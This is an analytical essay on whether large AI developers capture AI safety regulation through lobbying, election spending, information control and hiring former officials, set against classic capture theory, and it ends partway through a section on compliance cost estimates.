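# Regulatory Capture of AI Safety Rules by Incumbent Firms

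## What regulatory capture is and how to test for it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on policymakers. The policymakers may be legislators or agency officials, and the outcome may be a statute, the way an agency enforces it, or the absence of any rule. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, broadcasters and banks. It is now a common charge in disputes over AI safety. Some critics say the largest AI developers ask for strict safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Others say the same companies use their money and access to keep safety rules weak.

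Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), adapted this definition from older social science and stress that both parts are necessary. A bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leaves the public no worse off. Some lobbying benefits the public, because companies often know things about their technology that officials do not.

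### Stigler's theory

The modern theory begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most earlier writers had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation burdens the industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought these cases rare.

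His reasoning starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power in four ways: to get a subsidy, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitutes for its product (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and to fix prices. Control over entry is usually worth more than cash, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain the US quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash as attractive, except that refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

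He argues that voters tolerate such arrangements because it is impractical for them to study and vote on each one. They leave the decision to representatives, and the few firms with much at stake press their case harder than the many consumers who each lose a little. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the same logic to AI and concludes that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench the big technology companies they are supposed to restrain.

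Stigler's evidence was statistical. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where average rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. That pattern fits his theory, but it shows only who stood to gain, not who acted. Stigler filled this gap by inference, because he held that one should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that any regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The now familiar label came later. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic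 Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

### Rules that are too weak, and degrees of capture

Stigler wrote about industries that want regulation, but many industries want less of it, so later scholars widened the concept. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's intent and action. This includes what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule loosened or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised, which removed protections without equivalent replacements.

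In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that pressure to shrink regulation is "probably" now considerably more common than pressure to extend it. Part of the reason is that all firms in an industry can agree on lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. Their judgment is an informed impression, not a count. They quote a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture scarce, and they think that is still broadly correct.

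Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss speak of weak capture when industry influence makes a rule worse than it should be but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it outright. A little algebra makes the boundary exact. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its ordinary costs, *C* the further loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is weak as long as

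*B* − *K* − *C* ≥ *η*

and strong once *C* is larger than *B* − *K* − *η*. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and any positive net benefit will do, so that *η* is close to zero. Lobbying that destroys 20 of the benefits leaves a net gain of 40, which is weak capture. Lobbying that destroys 70 leaves a net loss of 10.

The distinction matters in practice because people who allege capture often go on to recommend deregulation. For a weakly captured rule, deregulation does more harm than the capture itself. It makes even less sense when industry has made a rule ineffective, since the sensible response may be to replace it with a stronger one.

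### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how people acting on principle and people acting out of self-interest come to support the same regulation. His example is American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because they made more money when the legal shops were shut. Neither group had to deceive the other or even talk to it.

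The R Street Institute, a US think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI safety. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the large AI developers as potential bootleggers who would gain by supporting rules that raise their rivals' costs more than their own. It concludes that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly. R Street gives a good reason to be suspicious, but it infers a bad outcome too quickly from a possible motive. It does not identify an AI safety law that incumbents obtained in this way, and its case relies on the assumption that the rules in question do little good.

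That assumption needs separate proof. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist and an admirer of Stigler, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of his examples. US drug law requires companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies bear the expense more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. A large drug company may support testing requirements for selfish reasons, but patients still need to know whether the drug works.

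A company's motive for opposing a rule is an equally poor guide to whether the rule serves the public, which depends on what the rule does. The company may object because the rule would cut into its profits, because the rule is badly written, or, quite often, for both reasons.

### The three-part test

A charge of capture requires documented influence by the industry, a rule that changed because of that influence, and harm to the public compared with a realistic alternative. A motive and a beneficiary are not enough. This test follows Carpenter and Moss's evidentiary standards but is slightly easier to pass, because they also require proof that the industry intended to push policy away from the public interest. Intent is hard to prove because records show what a company asked for much more often than what it intended.

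The classic case is the US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled airline routes and fares from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Stigler cited it, and it shows how much work each part of the test takes.

On influence, Borenstein and Rose (2014) write in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that the airline industry "succeeded in establishing" a protective system in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. But the government also wanted such a system, because after years of depression officials too distrusted "destructive competition", and because it wanted a healthy aviation industry for national defence.

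The Act changed the rules by giving existing airlines the right to keep their routes, and the Board then admitted no new national ("trunk") carrier for four decades. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a brief from an advocacy group, counts 79 airlines that had applied for trunk status since 1950. Mergers reduced the sixteen original trunk carriers to eleven by the late 1970s, although passenger traffic had been growing by about 14 to 16 per cent a year. An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. According to Borenstein and Rose, 23 of the hundred busiest city pairs were effectively monopolies in 1958, and another 57 were duopolies.

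Researchers could measure harm unusually well because airlines that flew only within California fell outside the Board's jurisdiction and could set lower fares. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, used their record to conclude that the Board had let regulated airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they would have without it. Yet the regulated airlines did not earn consistently high profits. Unable to compete on price, they competed with frequent flights and new aircraft, and over twelve years they filled only 59 per cent of their coach seats, against 71 per cent for the Californian carriers. Jordan argues that aircraft manufacturers and airline employees collected part of what passengers overpaid. So the public can lose a great deal from a protective rule even when the protected firms gain less than they hoped.

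Carpenter and Moss think the CAB is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standards. Even in this case, they say, proof that the industry's action and intent caused the policy shift remains "elusive".

Most cases are harder to establish because influence often leaves no written record. Companies and officials talk in private, and an unspoken threat of a lawsuit or a hostile campaign can be enough to sway a decision. Officials who deal with an industry every day may also come to see its problems as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. When a document does survive, people tend to read too much into it. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because it would in time adopt the railroads' view.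 Scholars have quoted the letter for generations as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it shows what one interested party expected of the Commission and is no evidence of what the Commission did.

Causation is even harder to establish, because legislators hear from many groups at once and may change a bill in ways that suit a company for unrelated reasons, such as cost, law or party politics. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations, and later writers treated this as capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of it. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Capture is also hard to identify in technical fields such as AI. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that when regulators depend on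 companies for information, they may reach decisions that look friendly to industry while honestly pursuing the public interest.

Harm to the public interest is hard to test for because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as a workable measure. That helps when an agency strays from its instructions, but it helps little when the dispute is over what the statute should say, as it usually is with AI. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A test for harm also has to compare the law with something that could really have happened, such as an earlier draft of the same bill, a rule in force elsewhere, or no rule, because every law falls short of a perfect one.

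Showing that a company influenced a rule, or likes it, is not enough to pass this test, however large the company's lobbying budget. After US workplace regulators limited cotton dust in textile mills, the large firms complied and then stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but broad public support or legislative inertia would also explain why the standard survived. The test is strict enough that some cases of real capture will fail it, so failing means only that capture is unproven. Carpenter and Moss accept this limit because they think scholars and journalists now diagnose capture far too often.

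### The basic terms of AI safety regulation

The incumbents, meaning the firms already established in the market, are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are also incumbents, as large investors and suppliers of computing power, and so is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Their position is less secure than that of the airlines the CAB regulated. According to research cited by R Street, the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind.

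AI safety rules typically place four kinds of duty on such developers. A developer may have to publish a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It may also have to report serious incidents to a public authority and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Some proposals also require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the developer's practices or models. These duties differ considerably in cost and in how much they reveal, so dropping the audit from a bill changes its substance even if the safety plan remains.

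Lawmakers also have to decide who is covered. Many use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A common figure is 10^26, or a hundred million billion billion, arithmetic operations. Computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a high threshold spares small firms. Raising the threshold can exempt a company without any change to the duties in the rule.

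Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that other people can run and modify the model. Once others have copies, the developer cannot recall them or reliably monitor their use. A duty to control what users do with a model is therefore much harder to meet for an open-weight developer than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

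In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate AI, and much of the activity has been in the states. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures within a year. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how far that preemption reaches. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while a federal ceiling overrides them. If Congress sets a low ceiling, or forbids state rules without writing its own, developers end up with fewer duties than before.

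## How companies influence AI policy: money, information and staff

AI companies pay lobbyists, finance election campaigns, supply officials with information about their technology and hire people who have worked in government. These activities are legal in the United States if companies follow the disclosure and ethics rules, and they are much easier to document than their effects. Lobbying reports record what a company spent in a quarter, but measuring the effect of that spending requires estimating what legislators would have done without the lobbying.

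### Lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must disclose their spending every quarter. The table shows recent figures for six large companies. The 2025 figures are based on Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. The latest exact figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Entries that give only a limit or a usual level are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which reports The Verge's reading of the filings.

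| Federal lobbying, $ million | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | almost 6 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 3.6 | 5.3 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | about 3 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | no more than 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | about 1 at most | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | no more than 1 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, but their combined total of $5.79 million was slightly less than Meta spent alone. Their spending has grown quickly from a low base. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $640,000 in all of 2024. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while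 Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

Some of these figures conflict. Digi.no gives Google about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with $5.3 million in a single quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, well above the sum of their filings. According to Infobae, the gap arises because Nvidia reports under a definition in tax law, while the other two use the one in lobbying law. Both sources show spending rising. POGO counts about $37 million from the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

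Other totals are too broad to show what companies spend on lobbying over AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure covers all their clients and every kind of AI issue. Meta's filings cover everything the company lobbies on, including content moderation and digital taxes.

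This money mostly pays for contact with policymakers. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the six companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. They meet officials in private, invite them to dinners and organise panels. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel obliged to accept such meetings because refusing looks like a snub. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter.

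The filings name bills and topics. Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But companies do not have to disclose what they asked for, so a reader cannot tell whether they wanted a provision strengthened or removed. Their public statements do not fully settle this either. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations can also oppose a rule on behalf of members who would rather not do so under their own names. A congressional staffer told the researchers that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose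 AI.

Personal access hardly appears in lobbying spending totals, because a phone call from a chief executive to a president costs almost nothing, but it may matter more than a year of paid lobbying. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell some advanced chips to China.

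The effect of this spending on policy is harder to establish. Companies lobby hardest when a rule threatens them, so heavy spending can accompany a strict rule as easily as a weak one. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and that would be enough reason for a company to hire more lobbyists even if it expected to lose on most of them.

Political scientists have made more progress with rules that agencies write, because they can compare what each group requested with the final text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others used more data and found that well-resourced participants, particularly businesses, had more effect on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued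 between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they rejected, which Love argues was meant to build a record that would stand up in court. Studies that use software to analyse large numbers of comments have found, at best, weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

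This research covers written comments and the resources behind them, and lobbying Congress may work differently. Still, it gives little reason to treat total spending as a measure of influence. For the three-part test, the filings show that companies tried to influence policy, but not whether any rule changed.

### Election spending

Companies and their executives can also try to change who makes the rules. In the United States they can do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of committees dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and investors in the company have backed since August 2025, favours light regulation. Public First, which appeared some months later to counter it, calls for stricter rules. Its donors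 include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the Public First network, on condition that the nonprofit did not use the money for election campaigning. The gift may still free up the nonprofit's other money for campaigning.

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries and about $8.5 million ahead of the general election, according to an investigation by The Intercept that Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) summarises. Political groups and candidates raised more than $16 billion in the same election cycle, so the networks' spending equalled less than 0.5 per cent of that total. But they concentrated it on a small number of close primaries, where a few million dollars have much more effect than in a national campaign.

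The most expensive of these fights was in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI in New York, was running for Congress. Spending for and against him reached $21.3 million. Opponents of his candidacy wanted lighter regulation, while groups that favoured stricter rules spent to defend him.

The vote in a single district cannot show how much either side's money achieved, because both sides spent large sums and the candidates differed on much besides AI. The more important effect may be on legislators elsewhere, who could conclude that an AI safety bill will bring a well-funded opponent in their next primary. Wei and colleagues heard of a similar reaction to a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did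 not. One expert said that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who quietly drops a bill for this reason leaves no vote or amendment for researchers to find. Deterrence is therefore easy to assert without proof, and on present evidence it remains a plausible suspicion.

After the primaries, the networks pulled back. Only about 5 per cent of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, and much of the rest went to districts that one party was almost certain to win. Spending in those districts can do little to change the winner, though it may earn goodwill from a future member of Congress. The Intercept links the retreat to public hostility towards data centres and to worries about jobs and energy use. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, about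 three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less inclined to vote for a candidate. People often misjudge what will affect their vote, but the result gives campaigns a reason to keep their distance from the committees.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, including Nvidia. Supporters of light regulation did not get a Congress that would leave the industry alone, but their spending was far too small to decide a national election.

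Political money was also spent in favor of AI regulation in this contest, by Public First, which had support from people linked to one of the largest developers. This complicates a common description of money in AI politics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of it was on the side of no regulation. Public First's aims were not necessarily public-spirited, since a company can also gain from strict rules, but its spending shows that the industry had no single position for politicians to adopt.

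### Information and the terms of debate

Officials who regulate AI depend on others to explain what the technology can do, what might go wrong and what a rule would cost. Companies are well placed to explain these things, and they can influence policy through what they tell officials, what they leave out and which problems they call urgent.

Wei and colleagues studied these channels through 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024. They interviewed congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and a philanthropic foundation. Thirteen interviews were with people in the United States and four with people in Europe. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

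| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials, directly or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers, or supply computing power they cannot afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold some facts about their systems and publicise others |
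| Status | 7 | Benefit from the prestige of engineers and chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence what journalists report |

Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, and one mentioned swamping officials with more material than they can read. Interviewees might answer differently after the 2026 elections.

The experts gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies regularly told officials that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win a race with China. They also published their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees worried that these would become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. Once a hearing turns to engineering details, groups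 that want to discuss jobs or civil rights have little to contribute. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful, since voluntary practices can be useful and rules need to be technically sound.

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought barriers to entry were a minor concern in a field where a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products and so had no market position to protect. The second reason is much weaker now that Bloomberg Government describes OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the most highly valued start-ups in history.

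Most of the interviewees also did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. This is an informed judgment about early 2024, when there was little US regulation of such systems to capture. The counts in the table measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed any law. The researchers interviewed 17 people, some of whom they found through referrals, so the results may not represent the wider field.

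Congressional hearings show more directly who gets to speak. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, who testified for about 15 hours, came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they used the hearings to promote an account of AI that made some forms of regulation seem impractical or even un-American. An invitation to testify is an advantage, but senators choose whom to invite, often because they want to question the companies in public.

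### Counting reports of capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole range of industry tactics. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, political contributions, sponsorship of research, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about technology. They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

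The list is a useful guide to where to look for industry influence, but the count of 249 is much less informative. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had built up while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. These large differences suggest that the totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read.

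The results also depend on who labelled the articles. Two members of the team labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set, dropping any label that one of them thought had too little evidence. This is a reasonable method, but another team could well have arrived at different results.

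Even with perfect agreement, the count would not measure capture. A news report about a lobbying meeting counts as an instance whether or not the meeting changed a rule. A report that a company broke copyright or privacy law also counts, although a company can break a law without influencing the people who wrote it. And newspapers may never report the most effective influence. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show cause and effect. In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the findings as showing the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their data support the more modest claim that journalists report many kinds of industry tactics and that companies often defend these tactics with the same few arguments.

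The paper cites some stronger evidence on the media. A 2024 analysis of the New York Times's reporting on AI found that 67 per cent of the quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Some imbalance is unavoidable because journalists need to quote the companies they write about, but a legislator who follows AI mainly through the press will hear far more from developers than from their critics.

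### Evidence in public comments

Before adopting a new rule, US agencies generally have to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. They also issue open requests for information. Critics worry about information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to rely on them. Tran and colleagues tested whether AI companies do this, using 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, duplicates and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to find the evidence each comment cited, and checked its performance against documents they had labelled by hand.

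Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, contrary to the usual picture of companies overwhelming officials with research. University comments cited roughly eight times as many research articles as business comments. Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that includes company blog posts, news articles and some technical reports. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, which suggests some firms leave detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them.

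Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, but they found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common in every group, though 38 organisations accounted for about 55 per cent of it. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. The researchers treat the preprint finding as a lead for further study.

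Companies may still have an information advantage. The study counts references to sources, and what a regulator most needs from a developer may have no published source. A comment that describes how a company's safety tests failed, for example, could be more useful than one with fifty footnotes. The study also cannot show which comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals and requests have not yet led to regulation. Companies may also see little need to argue their case thoroughly in public comments when they can do so in private meetings. The study does establish that companies have not crowded out other sources of evidence in public comments, the one channel open to everyone.

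### Staff

Former officials are valuable to companies because they know how decisions get made and who makes them, and because their former colleagues in government trust them. Experts told Wei and colleagues that movement between Congress and the industry was already widespread in early 2024, and that many AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former congressional staff. One expert predicted that the people who wrote the first AI rules would be especially sought after.

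In 2023 a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums that year. The hire may have helped Microsoft get a second representative, but the company's size and its investment in OpenAI could also explain it. Having two representatives at a forum also does not show that Microsoft changed any law.

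The second case concerns Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He later became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements. This is better evidence than the Microsoft case because it connects a former official, a company's interest and a specific provision, but it does not show how much he influenced the governments and legislators who negotiated the Act.

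Ethics rules cover only part of this activity. Under section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, a highly paid Senate aide may not lobby the Senate for one year after leaving. The aide may still join a company immediately and may generally advise colleagues who lobby, for example by telling them which senators are undecided and what would persuade them. Section 208 bars executive branch officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies.

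Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the 100 articles they studied: six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. Four involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office. These cases are more concerning than a change of job because the official stands to gain personally from a decision. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions, but the investigation alone does not show that they did.

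Companies can also pay for staff inside government. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding or depend on outside money, which companies can provide. Congressional offices get technical knowledge they could not otherwise afford. The former congressional staffer in the study thought that offices with more technical expertise were somewhat less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. Better-informed staff may recognise unworkable proposals, or they may bring the industry's assumptions with them. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the proposals they turned down would have worked.

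The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Two did not see it as a major problem in AI policy at the time. Others expected it to grow once regulation gave companies more to gain from a friendly interpretation of the rules, and one thought it might eventually reach the scale of the defence industry. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists after the 2026 elections, when Democrats were about to take over Congress and Huang was due to testify before House and Senate panels. The company already employed plenty of people who understood chips, which suggests that companies hire lobbyists for their political connections rather than their technical knowledge.

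### Do regulators need the industry's knowledge?

Defenders of industry involvement usually argue that officials cannot write workable AI rules without it. This argument has considerable merit, as Wei and colleagues accept. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies can also have an honest reason to help, because a badly designed rule costs them money even when they support its purpose.

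How strong the argument is depends on the kind of information regulators need. They can get published research on AI from sources other than companies, and the comment study suggests that universities and civil society groups already supply more of it than companies do. Regulators have few alternatives for unpublished facts, because only the developer knows what was in its training data, what its internal tests found, how often its safeguards failed and what a new requirement would cost it.

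But those are also the facts that companies have most reason to select carefully. Experts in nine of the 17 interviews named control of information as an important channel. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still normally published such details. Another said that companies offer officials examples of responsible conduct to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. Such information may be accurate and still mislead, because officials cannot see what the company left out.

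The former congressional staffer gave an example from another industry. A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who used to work on preventing cybercrime, and sent some of them to a congressional hearing. They gave legislators useful information mixed with claims that suited their employer. The legislators had invited these witnesses for knowledge they themselves lacked, so they could not easily tell the two apart.

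Regulators therefore need facts from the industry, but this need justifies less than companies usually claim. A company can know its own model better than anyone and still have no special insight into how much risk the public should accept. An agency can require the company to hand over test results and incident reports without giving it a say in where to set a compute threshold.

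## How strict safety rules can protect large developers from competitors

A safety rule can help a large developer even when every company has the same duties, because the cost of compliance often depends little on a company's size. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a company gains an advantage by supporting a burden that is heavier for its competitors than for itself. Of the forms of capture that critics allege in AI, this is the closest to Stigler's original theory.

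### How a shared cost becomes an advantage

Many compliance costs are largely fixed. Lawyers and engineers need about as long to write a safety plan for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. If a rule costs every developer the same amount *F* a year, a developer with annual revenue *R* spends *F*/*R* of it on compliance, a share that shrinks as revenue grows.

If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.01 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $50 million pays 10 per cent. The small developer may have to raise its prices, cut its research or leave the market, and some of its customers will move to the large one. If the large developer keeps ten cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs only $50 million in new sales, or 0.1 per cent of its revenue, to recover the cost of the rule. Any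 new sales beyond that leave it better off than it was without the rule, even if its complaints about the expense are sincere.

If the rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the small developer would pay nothing, and the burden would fall hardest on challengers just above the threshold. For them, $5 million is about 1 per cent of revenue, a hundred times the share that the largest company pays. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, that is a tenth of their profit. A company just below the threshold would also have a reason to delay growing past it. The threshold would therefore spare start-ups but leave a smaller barrier for the companies most likely to threaten an incumbent.

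This arithmetic probably overstates the advantage in frontier AI. Some compliance costs grow with size, since a company with more users has more incidents to report. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a young developer can afford, because investors pay for much of its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) puts the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Compliance costing $5 million would add 1 per cent to a $500 million development budget, which would rarely decide whether a company enters the market.

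### Published estimates of the cost

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of powerful models report to it every quarter. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) covered training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

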